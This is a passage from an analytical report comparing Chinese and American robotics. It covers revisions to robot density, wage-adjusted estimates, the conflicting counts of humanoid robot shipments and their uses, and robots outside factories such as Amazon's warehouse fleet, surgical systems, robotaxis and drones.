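This could affect the comparison between China and the United States, because car makers took 35 per cent of the robots installed in the United States in 2025 but only 22 per cent of those installed in China. Density within the car industry shows only whether Chinese car plants use more robots per worker than American ones. The IFR's paid yearbook gives separate densities for car makers and for the rest of manufacturing in more than 20 countries. An assessor who buys it should check the source of the Chinese employment figures, because a count limited to urban non-private units would distort an industry figure just as it distorted the national one.

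### Adjusting for wages

ITIF argues that robot density makes high-wage countries look better than they should and low-wage countries look worse, because factories with expensive workers have more reason to buy robots. A $100,000 robot system pays for itself in two years if it replaces work that costs $50,000 a year in wages, but takes eight years if the same work costs $12,500. ITIF therefore estimates how many robots a country should have given its manufacturing wages and compares that with how many it has.

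The method dates from ITIF's *US Lags Robot Adoption, New Report Shows* (2018), which ranked the United States sixteenth of 27 countries. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) found that in 2021 China had eight times as many robots as its wages predicted, South Korea had 4.8 times as many, and the United States had 70 per cent of the predicted number. The "12 times" in the title is the ratio between the Chinese and American results. The South China Morning Post reported that by March 2024 ITIF had raised the Chinese result to 12½ times the prediction. ITIF (2024) kept the American result at 70 per cent.

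These results used the old Chinese density, which ITIF put at 322 robots per 10,000 workers for 2021. The IFR's revision cut China's density to about 30 per cent of its former value. Applying the same cut to ITIF's results reduces China's robot use from eight times the level its wages predict to about 2.4 times, and from 12½ times to just under 4. This correction is rough because it leaves ITIF's prediction for each country unchanged. China would still have more robots than its wages predict and the United States fewer, but China's wage-adjusted lead would fall from nearly eighteen to one to about five to one.

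ITIF attributes the Chinese result to government policy, especially subsidies. It reports that in 2018 Guangdong province planned to invest about $135 billion in helping firms replace workers with machines. But it doubts such figures, noting that the Boston Consulting Group put subsidies at around $6 billion, and accepts that some firms may have overstated their robot use to collect the money. The wage comparison cannot show that policy is the cause. China has far more electronics plants than other countries, and these plants use many robots. Chinese robots are also usually cheaper, as ITIF notes, and in the example above halving the price of the system would cut the eight-year payback to four. The wage adjustment helps assess whether a country has automated more than its labour costs would suggest, but it doesn't measure how automated the country is.

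### Two opposite misreadings

The old figures led many people to believe that China had more robots per worker than the United States. ITIF wrote in 2023 that China had 18 per cent more, and at least one scorecard of the two countries used the old density. Both census counts contradict that belief. In July 2026, ITIF stated that China "has already surpassed the United States in robot adoption", which is correct for the number of robots but wrong for robots per worker. *A Time to Act* (ITIF, 2025) describes American adoption as extremely low, which fits the wage-adjusted results much better than it fits a US density more than twice the world average.

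It would be the opposite mistake to conclude from the revision that China lags in robotics overall, because the revision did not reduce China's robot stock or its yearly installations. It also did not affect robots per dollar of output, which does not depend on the number of workers. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Aaron Prather of ASTM International, a standards organisation, welcomed the new data but wrote that observers would need to "rethink how we see China as a robot power", though he limited this to "certain data points".

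China may also have a very large group of highly automated factories despite its average density of 193. If plants employing 40 million people held 80 per cent of China's robots, their density would be about 460, close to Germany's 469, and they would employ three times as many people as all American manufacturing. The IFR has not published the figures needed to test this, but it pointed out in April that a high national density would require robots in China's rural regions as well as its manufacturing hubs.

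China is also catching up on density. Burnstein, the president of A3, told Demaitre that China was likely to advance quickly at its current pace. China's density rose by 16 per cent in 2025 and that of the United States by 5 per cent, and at those rates China would draw level in about five years. If each country instead keeps adding as many robots per 10,000 workers as it did in 2025 (27 in China and 16 in the United States), China would need about twelve years. The slower estimate is more plausible, because to raise its stock by another 16 per cent China would have to install about 370,000 robots more than it retires, and it installed 354,000 in total in 2025, its record year.

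## Count the humanoid robots: why estimates differ and where the robots go

Robot density leaves out humanoids because the IFR surveys their makers separately. The most quoted counts come from market research firms and Chinese industry bodies, whose totals for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 humanoids worldwide to more than 40,000 from Chinese makers alone. Nobody disputes that Chinese companies make most of them. The totals alone do not show what the robots are doing.

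### Five totals for the same six months

Smart Analytics Global, an American research firm, has the lowest total, at about 19,100 humanoids, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese makers, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

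Two Chinese industry bodies gave much higher estimates. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put them at over 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

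AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, and Unitree are the two largest makers. Subtracting their robots from each total shows where the research firms disagree.

| Counter | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |

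IDC has the highest total of the three, even though it counts the fewest Unitree robots, because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the others. IDC may follow more companies or count machines that the others exclude. The extra robots were probably not toys. IDC puts world revenue at more than $740 million. If the smaller makers had sold mostly toys, AgiBot's and Unitree's robots would have had to average around $50,000 each to reach that total, far more than either company seems to earn per robot.

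The figure of 40,000 is harder to believe. Counterpoint gives the top five makers 86 per cent of shipments, which leaves about 3,100 robots for the other makers. They would have had to ship about 21,000 for the total to reach 40,000. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so this isn't impossible, but the committee more likely counted something broader, such as robots produced or very small models. Both Chinese bodies also exist to promote the industry. Their totals are best left out of any comparison until they publish their definitions.

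### Wheels, height and price

Counts of humanoid robots differ in whether they include two-armed robots on wheeled bases. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) lists wheeled humanoids as one of the fastest-growing categories. Unitree's own figure of over 5,500 humanoids for 2025 excludes them, according to *宇树科技科创板IPO注册获批 A股“具身智能第一股”即将登场* (2026) in the Shanghai financial newspaper 上海证券报. AgiBot sells full-size, half-size and wheeled models, so a ranking of Unitree and AgiBot may compare different kinds of robot.

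All three research firms seem to count wheeled robots as humanoids, so that part of the definition probably does not explain the gap between their estimates. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global both rank Galbot third, and its range includes a wheeled two-armed robot for factories and warehouses. The definition matters more when someone compares a company's own figure with a research firm's total.

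Size makes a bigger difference to what a unit is worth. IDC calls a humanoid full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall (张, *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*). Only about 1,300 of the 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size by IDC's count, CGTN (2026) reports. ITIF missed this distinction and attributes all of AgiBot's 2025 sales to the A2, a full-size model.

Humanoid robot prices vary enormously. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) describes a 94-centimetre humanoid from Noetix Robotics that costs 9,998 yuan, or about $1,400. The American company Agility Robotics has orders worth more than $300 million for about 1,000 of its next Digit robots. That works out to about $300,000 a robot, though multi-year contracts may well include software and service.

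Value figures for 2025 show a smaller Chinese lead. CCID Media, a Chinese research publisher, put China at 84.7 per cent of world shipments but only 53.8 per cent of the world market by value, according to *宇树科技IPO跑出“光速” 刷新科创板审核纪录* (叶, 2026). If both percentages cover the same robots, those from other countries sold for nearly five times as much on average, but the coverage may differ. CCID values the Chinese market at 1.55 billion yuan, yet Unitree alone earned 868 million yuan from humanoids that year, and AgiBot's total revenue was 1.05 billion. Unless much of AgiBot's revenue came from other products, CCID's value figure must cover less than Chinese makers' worldwide sales, perhaps only sales inside China.

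### Ordered, built, shipped or sold

Unitree's listing on the Shanghai stock exchange produced the best data on any humanoid maker. Its prospectus shows that it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. In *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*, written for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) explains that buyers had not yet signed for the 296 robots that were shipped but not recorded as sold.

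Unitree (2026) gave higher figures in a January press statement than in its prospectus. It reported shipping over 5,500 robots, counting only those "actually sold and delivered to end customers", whereas the prospectus puts that number at 5,215. It also claimed output of more than 6,500, nearly 800 above the prospectus figure, perhaps because it used a looser definition of a finished robot in January. The prospectus is a stock-exchange filing and deserves more trust than the press statement.

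A growing company's production figures are well above its deliveries. In August 2026, Unitree announced that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026). It had built roughly 6,300 by the end of 2025, so it built about 11,700 in the next seven and a half months. The research firms estimate that it shipped 5,000 to just over 7,000 in the first six of those months. The same article overstates recent output when it concludes that Unitree made 7,000 humanoids in three months. It subtracts the 11,000 built by May from the 18,000 total, but the May figure covers only one model, the G1.

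IDC estimated that makers had taken orders for more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, about twice the number they shipped that year (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*).

A leased robot may be counted as shipped without ever being sold. Counterpoint reports that rental companies in China widely use AgiBot's half-size X2 for performances. Each robot in a rental fleet counts as one shipment however much it is used, and if the maker keeps ownership, there may be no sale. Robots that makers use themselves create a similar problem. Morgan Stanley forecasts only external sales and leaves out these robots, along with prototypes and trials, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). That rule would exclude almost all of Tesla's robots.

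Even the word "installations", which seems to describe robots at work, can mislead. Counterpoint Research evidently uses it and "shipments" for the same number. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts installations, but in August the firm forecast more than 50,000 shipments for 2026 and called this growth of 210 per cent, which implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025.

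### Growth since 2025

Estimates for 2025 already differed widely. Omdia, another research firm, counted about 13,000 humanoids worldwide, Counterpoint 16,000 and IDC about 18,000. One reason may be that Unitree had not yet published a figure when the first estimates appeared. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* notes that Unitree's own figure was well above several firms' estimates for the company.

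Growth calculations need counts from the same source throughout. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). So the market had more than doubled its 2025 total with three months to go. Counterpoint's full-year forecast of 50,000 now looks low, because makers would reach it by shipping only 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than in the third. Comparing Omdia's 13,000 for 2025 with the committee's 40,000 for half of 2026 would suggest that the yearly rate had risen sixfold, but much of that rise would come from switching sources.

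### Made in China or sold in China

TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (September 2026) reported IDC's figures and stated that "China shipped" more than 19,000 humanoids. Seven weeks earlier, the same site had put Chinese makers' share of the market at more than 97 per cent. A reader who saw both might think Chinese makers had lost about a fifth of the world market over the summer.

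IDC's two percentages measure different things. According to Koetsier, Chinese makers supplied 95 per cent of the robots, and Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent. The number TechNode attributes to China, a little over 19,000, is consistent with the customers' share, since it equals 77.9 per cent of the total of nearly 25,000. It cannot be the number that Chinese companies made, because 95 per cent of the same total is about 23,700.

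If Chinese makers shipped 23,700 robots and Chinese customers bought at most 19,400 of them, at least 4,300 went abroad. Buyers outside China took about 5,500 humanoids in all, so Chinese companies supplied at least three-quarters of them. The 95 per cent share is the right figure for assessing who makes humanoids, and the 78 per cent share for assessing where people use them.

Customs data cannot yet confirm the split between Chinese and foreign buyers. China exported more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If all of them were humanoids, Chinese customers could have bought no more than about 60 per cent of the world total. But "biomimetic" means modelled on living things, so the category probably includes robot dogs. Unitree alone sold 23,037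 of those in 2025.

The same confusion affects claims about companies. Semafor's *AgiBot passes Unitree as China’s top humanoid exporter* (2026) bases its headline on AgiBot's total shipments, which include robots sold in China. AgiBot may export very few. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives it over 45 per cent of the Chinese market, and 45 per cent of that market's 19,000 robots is 8,550, nearly every robot AgiBot shipped. Either AgiBot sold almost all its robots in China, or someone calculated its share by dividing its worldwide shipments by the size of the Chinese market.

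### What each company has shipped

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 5,511 shipped, 5,215 sold | 5,000 to over 7,000 shipped | Prospectus for 2025; research firms for 2026 |
| AgiBot | about 5,200 shipped | 8,400 to 9,700 shipped | Research firms |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 sold | 921 full-size robots sold | ITIF for 2025; interim results for 2026 |
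| Figure | about 150 | no comparable figure | Industry estimate, unconfirmed |
| Agility | about 150 | no comparable figure | Industry estimate, unconfirmed |
| Tesla | about 150, for internal use | no comparable figure | Industry estimate |

Which company led in 2025 depends on the definition of a humanoid robot. IDC and Omdia ranked AgiBot first, but its total probably includes wheeled robots. Unitree's prospectus figure covers only robots with legs and is higher than both IDC's and Omdia's estimates for AgiBot.

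AgiBot is ahead in every estimate for 2026, but its own figure adds no independent support. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot puts its first-half shipments at 9,700 and credits Counterpoint. AgiBot doesn't need a research firm to know its own shipments, and Counterpoint may have got the number from AgiBot. AgiBot also disclosed half-year revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, almost double its revenue for all of 2025, which makes rapid growth quite believable whatever the exact unit count.

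Hong Kong-listed UBTECH ranks fourth by units but sells much more expensive robots. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* reports $87.6 million from 921 full-size humanoids and related services, or about $95,000 per robot. Unitree earned about 166,000 yuan, or $23,000, for each humanoid it sold in 2025. UBTECH's half-year humanoid revenue is therefore much closer to Unitree's than its share of shipments suggests.

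The evidence for the American figures is weak, but all of them are small. Unitree's prospectus lists about 150 robots each for Figure and Agility and notes that neither company has confirmed the number. ITIF lists 150 robots as "sold" by Tesla, but Tesla had not put Optimus on the market and built the robots mainly for its own development and testing. Fortune (2026) reports Omdia estimates of a few hundred or fewer each for Tesla and Figure. Even if every American estimate in the six-company table were tripled, Unitree alone would still have about four times the American total.

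### Laboratories, stages and shops

Entertainment, research and data production together accounted for more than 60 per cent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. In data production, people guide robots through tasks and record the movements to train AI models. Service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or helping shoppers, accounted for 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent, and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent.

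IDC's categories show a similar pattern. Koetsier reports that about 69 per cent of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier. But IDC's totals imply that the number of robots shipped to these users rose from about 3,900 in the first half of 2025 to about 17,000 a year later. Shipments to all other users rose from fewer than 800 to nearly 8,000. Practical uses are growing faster, but the older uses still account for most of the increase.

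Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict both firms. It classed more than 70 per cent of shipments as "industrial and commercial", up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, logistics and service add up to only 37 per cent, so the 70 per cent must include many robots used for performances. A robot hired to dance at a shopping centre is commercial, but an official who reads "industrial and commercial" may assume that the robots work in factories.

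Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 humanoids in six months, based on Counterpoint's shares. Chinese factories install about 177,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same length of time, more than forty times as many. Some of the 4,000 are in trials rather than regular production. Unitree's prospectus states that most humanoids on the market are still in testing and validation, and that the company's direct customers are mainly technology companies, research institutes and universities.

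Some humanoid robots do regular work. AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots inspect tablets on a production line run by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in Nanchang. More than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and led tours at a theme park in Hengqin since September, and ASDA uses 100 AgiBot robots as shopping guides in its stores. Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to parks, shops and other public places. These customers pay for a service, which is better evidence of demand than a sale to a laboratory. But a theme park may value robots for their novelty, and that demand could fade as visitors get used to them.

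### How much of the demand comes from the state

No published figure gives the share of humanoids that public bodies buy. The closest available is for government procurement of humanoids and associated systems, which rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million yuan in 2024, according to a Reuters review that Cheung cites. Unitree earned half as much, 107 million yuan, from humanoids in 2024. Public money was therefore a large part of a very small market that year. The market has since grown many times over, so the 2024 figure is a poor guide to the present share.

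The public share is probably higher than procurement data suggest, because most Chinese universities are public, and so are the data centres in IDC's largest group of users. The same Reuters review found that authorities had directed more than $20 billion toward humanoids and related technologies, more than 45 times IDC's figure of $440 million for worldwide humanoid revenue in 2025. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the $20 billion pays for research, factories and investment funds as well as robots, but they show how little of the industry's money has come from customers.

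In June 2026 the state began to organise demand more directly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the agency that supervises central state-owned enterprises launched a national programme to move humanoids into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. They aim to identify more than 100 high-value applications by the end of the year and to be able to deploy tens of thousands of robots. Provincial governments and central state-owned enterprises must provide real workplaces, bring robot makers and users together, and evaluate the effect on productivity, safety, reliability and costs. Cheung describes the approach as "validate one, deploy many", meaning that once a robot works at one site, similar sites copy the arrangement.

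The programme started too late to explain much of the growth in the first half of 2026. From the second half onward, it will make shipment figures harder to interpret, because a state-owned company may buy robots to meet a target whether or not they save money. If the ministries publish the required evaluations, these could help show which purchases save money and which only meet a target. A record of hours worked and tasks completed at 100 sites would be far more informative than another shipment total.

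Chinese officials have worried about overinvestment in humanoids. In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble, with more than 150 companies in the field and many of their products similar. Seven months later, two other government bodies launched the deployment programme. The two positions are compatible, since officials can want fewer weak companies and more customers for the strong ones. But the warning shows that Beijing does not treat high shipments as proof of a healthy market.

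### Whether early volume matters

ITIF argues that sales matter even when the robots do little useful work, because makers that produce more can cut costs and improve quality, which makes the leaders hard to catch. The argument has some force, since a motor or gearbox supplier earns the same from a robot used in a classroom as from one used in a factory, and orders for either pay for larger production lines.

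Unitree's robot dogs show the effect most clearly. The company's finance chief told investors that better production methods and larger purchases had cut costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 43.7 per cent in 2023 to 56.7 per cent in 2025 while prices fell.

The evidence for humanoids is much less clear. Unitree's humanoid margin fell from 69.3 per cent in 2024 to 63.2 per cent in 2025, while its average price, calculated as revenue divided by units, fell from about 199,000 yuan to 166,000. At those margins, the average humanoid cost about 61,000 yuan to make in both years, although volume rose tenfold. This calculation is rough because it uses shipments for 2024 and sales for 2025, and a shift toward better-equipped models could hide real savings. Still, it suggests that Unitree's buyers paid less mainly because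 the company accepted a lower margin.

Industry average prices are no better as a guide to cost. Koetsier reports that IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 average about $24,000 a robot, so the price must have dropped to around $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then risen by half. Manufacturing costs can hardly have moved like that, so the mix of large and small robots must have changed.

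Early volume also builds an industry only if customers keep buying. Unitree's revenue growth slowed from 333 per cent in 2025 to 68 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which the company blamed on weaker interest in the industry and stronger competition. Its revenue for the first nine months still grew 56 per cent from a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* describes Unitree as one of the few profitable Chinese humanoid makers. If research budgets tighten or audiences tire of dancing robots before factories start to buy in quantity, many of the smaller makers will probably close.

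The shipment figures are strong evidence that Chinese companies lead in making and selling humanoids, and reasonable evidence that they are building a supplier base that American companies lack. The figures are weak evidence of how much useful work the robots do, because a laboratory may buy a humanoid to study how to make it useful, and a state-owned company may buy one because it was told to. Tests of what the robots can do are a better guide to their usefulness.

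### How to read a shipment headline

1. Trace the number to whoever counted it, and treat articles that share a counter as one source.
2. Find out what happened to the robots. Orders, output, shipments and sales can differ by thousands, and a total that a company has built since its founding is not a year's sales.
3. Check whether wheeled and child-size machines count, and look for revenue as well as units.
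4. For any national share, ask whether it describes the makers or the buyers. If the article doesn't make this clear, multiply the share by the world total and compare the result with the makers' own figures.
5. Subtract AgiBot and Unitree, preferably using company filings, and ask whether the remaining makers could have shipped the rest.
6. Calculate growth only from one counter's figures for both periods.
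7. Before calling the robots "deployed", multiply the total by the share that went to manufacturing and logistics. For the first half of 2026, that turns Counterpoint's 22,000 into about 4,000.

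## Count the robots that factory statistics leave out: warehouses, hospitals, roads and drones

The United States does much better when a comparison includes robots outside factories. Amazon alone has more than a million of them, about two and a half times the number of industrial robots in the whole United States. American companies also lead in surgical robots and compete closely with Chinese ones in driverless taxis, while China dominates civilian drones. No organisation counts all these machines consistently, so the evidence ranges from company accounts to officials' estimates.

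### Amazon's million robots

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its one millionth robot. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*, reported in October 2026 that the fleet had passed a million, which readers could mistake for a new milestone. The 2025 announcement may also have counted every robot deployed since 2012, including those since retired. An October interview with Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, is better evidence of the fleet's size. He said that the company has more than a million robots, according to 仲 (2026), *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

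At their 2025 rate, American factories would need 26 years to install a million industrial robots.

Most of Amazon's robots do much simpler work than a factory arm. The company bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 for a machine that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item. A later model, Hercules, carries up to 1,250 pounds (567 kilograms) in the same way. Dresser said only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that handle goods or parcels directly, which is less than 1 per cent of the fleet. In early 2025, according to 仲, Amazon's Vulcan arm passed about a fifth of its requests to people because it could not plan a way to reach the item. It succeeded in 91 per cent of the picks it attempted.

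Many of Amazon's million machines may not count as robots under a strict definition. The international standard that the IFR follows excludes vehicles that keep to a path set by markers or outside commands, because they do not find their own way (Müller). Amazon describes Proteus, one of its newer models, as its first fully autonomous mobile robot, which suggests the earlier ones needed more guidance. Amazon also uses a central AI system, DeepFleet, to coordinate the fleet's movements.

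Amazon's million robots work at more than 300 sites around the world, and the millionth went to Japan. Amazon builds them in the United States, so all of them are evidence of American manufacturing, but only some belong in a count of robots used there. Amazon hasn't published that number.

Even with all of Amazon's robots added to its industrial stock, the United States would trail China in total numbers, with about 1.4 million machines against roughly 2.3 million industrial robots. Adding them would cut China's lead from more than five to one to about 1.6 to one, without counting any Chinese warehouse robots.

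Amazon's figures also show why robot density should not combine different kinds of robot. The company has about 1.5 million workers, according to Wilkins, so it has more than 6,000 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 323 in American factories. Amazon is clearly highly automated, but the two densities are not equivalent, because a robot that carries shelves replaces walking rather than a skilled trade such as welding.

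China has no single fleet as well known as Amazon's, and its robot makers mostly sell to other companies. Geek+, a Beijing company, reported in its 2025 listing documents that it had delivered about 56,000 mobile robots by the end of 2024, many of them to customers abroad. That is a running total of deliveries, so it doesn't show how many robots are still working or how many are in China. Hikrobot, owned by the camera maker Hikvision, is another large supplier. Comparing the two countries' warehouses fairly would require the number of mobile robots in use in each, which none of these company figures provides.

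### Why the IFR's service robot figures are weaker

The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), based on its yearly survey, counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. It does not give separate figures for China and the United States. The totals may also leave out most of Amazon's robots, because the survey collects sales figures from suppliers and Amazon builds robots for itself.

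The IFR's coverage of service robots is also far thinner than its nearly complete coverage of industrial robots. Müller lists 944 makers in the 2025 edition, but the figures come from only 294 of them, and 51 of those had not sold anything yet. The 2026 edition uses data from 238 suppliers. The IFR does not scale the results up to the whole industry, so every total is a minimum.

The set of companies also changes each year, and Müller strongly advises against comparing one edition with another. For consumer robots, mostly floor cleaners and other household machines, IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) gives sales of almost 20.1 million for 2024, and the next edition gives almost 34.2 million for 2025. Comparing the two suggests growth of 70 per cent, but the IFR reports 37 per cent. The IFR's growth rates are more reliable because it asks suppliers for two years of sales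 at once, though they can still be erratic for small groups. Sales of inspection and maintenance robots supposedly rose by 2,476 per cent in 2024, to just under 2,800 robots, which implies that the companies in the sample had sold only about 110 the year before.

Sales figures also leave out rented robots, which the IFR counts separately as a fleet. That fleet grew by 31 per cent to more than 24,500 in 2024. Renting is already the main business model for logistics robots in the United States, according to the IFR, so a comparison based on sales alone would miss much of the American market.

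The 2024 edition of the IFR's survey listed 199 makers of service and medical robots in the United States, 107 in China and 83 in Germany. This is the survey's most favorable headline figure for the United States, but it is a poor measure of output, because a start-up with one prototype counts the same as a company that ships 50,000 machines a year. In the 2025 edition, 19 of the 66 suppliers sampled from the Americas had no sales yet, compared with 5 of 107 from Asia and the Pacific. If the full list has the same pattern, the American total includes many more companies without sales than the Chinese total does.

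China probably leads by a wide margin in consumer robots. Its statistics bureau counted 18.6 million service robots made there in 2025, equal to more than half of the IFR's world total for consumer sales. The two figures use different definitions, so this ratio is not a market share. American production is small by comparison. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan that transferred ownership to its Chinese manufacturer.

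### Surgical robots

The American lead is clearest in hospitals. Intuitive Surgical, a Californian company, makes the da Vinci system, whose arms copy a surgeon's hand movements inside the patient's body. In its 2025 results, Intuitive reported an installed base of just over 11,000 systems worldwide, most of them in the United States. The installed base is the number of machines in hospitals at a given date, so it is comparable to the IFR's operational stock, but it rests on the company's own customer records. Surgeons performed more than 3 million da Vinci operations in 2025, Intuitive also reports, or nearly 300 per system. Few other robot makers publish such direct evidence that their machines do useful work.

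Intuitive's Chinese rivals were much smaller at the end of 2025. MicroPort MedBot and Edge Medical both sell systems for keyhole surgery in China and abroad, but their cumulative sales were in the hundreds at most. Intuitive has hundreds of systems in Chinese hospitals alone. The Chinese companies' sales are growing quickly, and Chinese hospitals have reasons to prefer them, including price and official support for domestic equipment. Any change in the lead will appear in yearly placements long before it appears in the installed base.

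The IFR's total is a poor measure of this contest because it counts different kinds of machines equally. The IFR reports 8,400 surgical robots sold in 2025, up 57 per cent, but Intuitive placed only about 1,700 da Vinci systems that year. Hospitals lease many of these, and the IFR may count leased systems separately from sales. Most of the 8,400 must therefore be other machines, such as guides for bone surgery. The category even includes machines with too little autonomy to meet the IFR's usual definition of a robot, because a surgeon must stay in control.

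The number of manufacturers also favors the United States but exaggerates the gap. The percentages in the IFR list work out to about 24 American companies that make medical robots and five Chinese ones. MicroPort MedBot, Edge Medical, Tinavi and Weigao would already account for four of those five, so the list probably misses several Chinese firms.

### Driverless taxis

Which country leads in driverless taxis can depend on whether one counts vehicles or rides. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 2,500 driverless cars in late 2025. Three Chinese companies, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, each reported roughly 1,000 or more around the end of that year, which gives China a somewhat larger combined fleet, although some of these cars operated in the Middle East rather than China.

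Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025, more than any Chinese rival. Baidu's quarterly reports add up to roughly 10 million, and adding rides from Pony.ai and WeRide would narrow the gap. Rides measure useful work better than fleet size does, because a fleet can include parked cars. The ride counts are not fully comparable, because Waymo's weekly totals cover paid rides, whereas Baidu reports rides provided to the public and has at times offered very large discounts.

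An assessor also has to check whether a robotaxi carried someone who could take over. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each vehicle, so those early rides should not be counted as driverless.

Both countries' fleets have been growing so fast that year-old figures can be misleading. Waymo aimed to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, more than three times its 2025 average, and Pony.ai aimed for about 3,000 vehicles. The 2025 figures suggest a close contest between the two countries, but naming a current leader would require comparing all four companies over the same quarter of 2026.

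Waymo develops its driving system in the United States, but Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds the body of Waymo's newest vehicle. Counting driverless cars by operator therefore classifies these vehicles as American, though they are partly Chinese.

### Civilian and military drones

China clearly leads in civilian drones. Market estimates commonly put the share of world sales held by DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, at 70 per cent or more, and no American company comes close in the consumer market. DJI's exact share is uncertain because the company does not publish unit sales, and some estimates measure revenue while others measure units.

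Registrations measure drone use. China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million drones on its register at the end of 2024, and the American regulator had roughly 800,000 in 2025. The real gap is probably smaller, because a hobbyist in the United States registers once for all the drones they own and the lightest recreational models need no registration, whereas China requires owners to register even those. Many of the drones in the United States are Chinese products, so the American count partly reflects DJI's sales.

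Military drone production is much harder to compare because neither government publishes a full count. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years. He also estimated that China could make more than 8 million a year. Driscoll was arguing for a larger American programme, and his estimate covers what Chinese factories could produce, not how many drones the Chinese military buys.

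Drone counts are also a poor guide to military strength, because a small drone that carries one grenade and a long-range aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars each count as one. China's civilian industry gives it a large advantage in making cheap drones quickly, while the United States has long experience with expensive ones. The public evidence supports a Chinese lead in production capacity, but it is not enough to rank the two military fleets.

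### Whether vehicles and drones belong in a robotics comparison

The technical case for counting driverless cars as robots is strong. Müller defines a robot as a programmed machine with some autonomy that moves itself, handles objects or positions them, and a driverless taxi fits that definition. Müller also accepts that delivery robots in traffic face much the same challenges as self-driving cars, yet the IFR counts only the delivery robots. VerWey uses the IFR's definition for statistics but notes that there is room for disagreement about it. According to VerWey, Nvidia expects everything that moves to become an autonomous robotic system. Nvidia sells chips for all these machines, so it benefits from a broad definition.

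A comparison that leaves out vehicles also omits driverless taxis, one of the strongest American results, and drones, one of the strongest Chinese ones. Driverless taxis are among the most demanding uses of AI in machines that work among the public.

One argument against including self-driving taxis in the count is that their success is weak evidence that a country can build a robot for a kitchen or an assembly line. A taxi has to perceive its surroundings and plan a route, but it never has to pick anything up. Drones are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that a person steers many of them. Müller excludes inspection machines that depend wholly on remote control and requires at least some basic autonomous function, such as navigation. Many camera drones can hold their position and fly home unaided, so many remain borderline under this rule.

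The difference in numbers is a bigger practical objection. Adding registered drones to industrial robots would almost double China's total, and most of the increase would be camera drones that cost less than a thousandth as much as some factory systems. Household cleaning robots would far outnumber everything else, since makers sold almost 57 consumer robots, including cleaners, for every industrial robot installed in 2025.

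A broad comparison should therefore include vehicles and drones, but count them separately. Claims about manufacturing can leave them out, but claims about autonomous machines or AI in the physical world should include both, because adding only robotaxis favours the United States and adding only drones favours China.

### Which country is ahead in each class

| Class | United States | China | What the figures measure | Ahead | Quality of the data |
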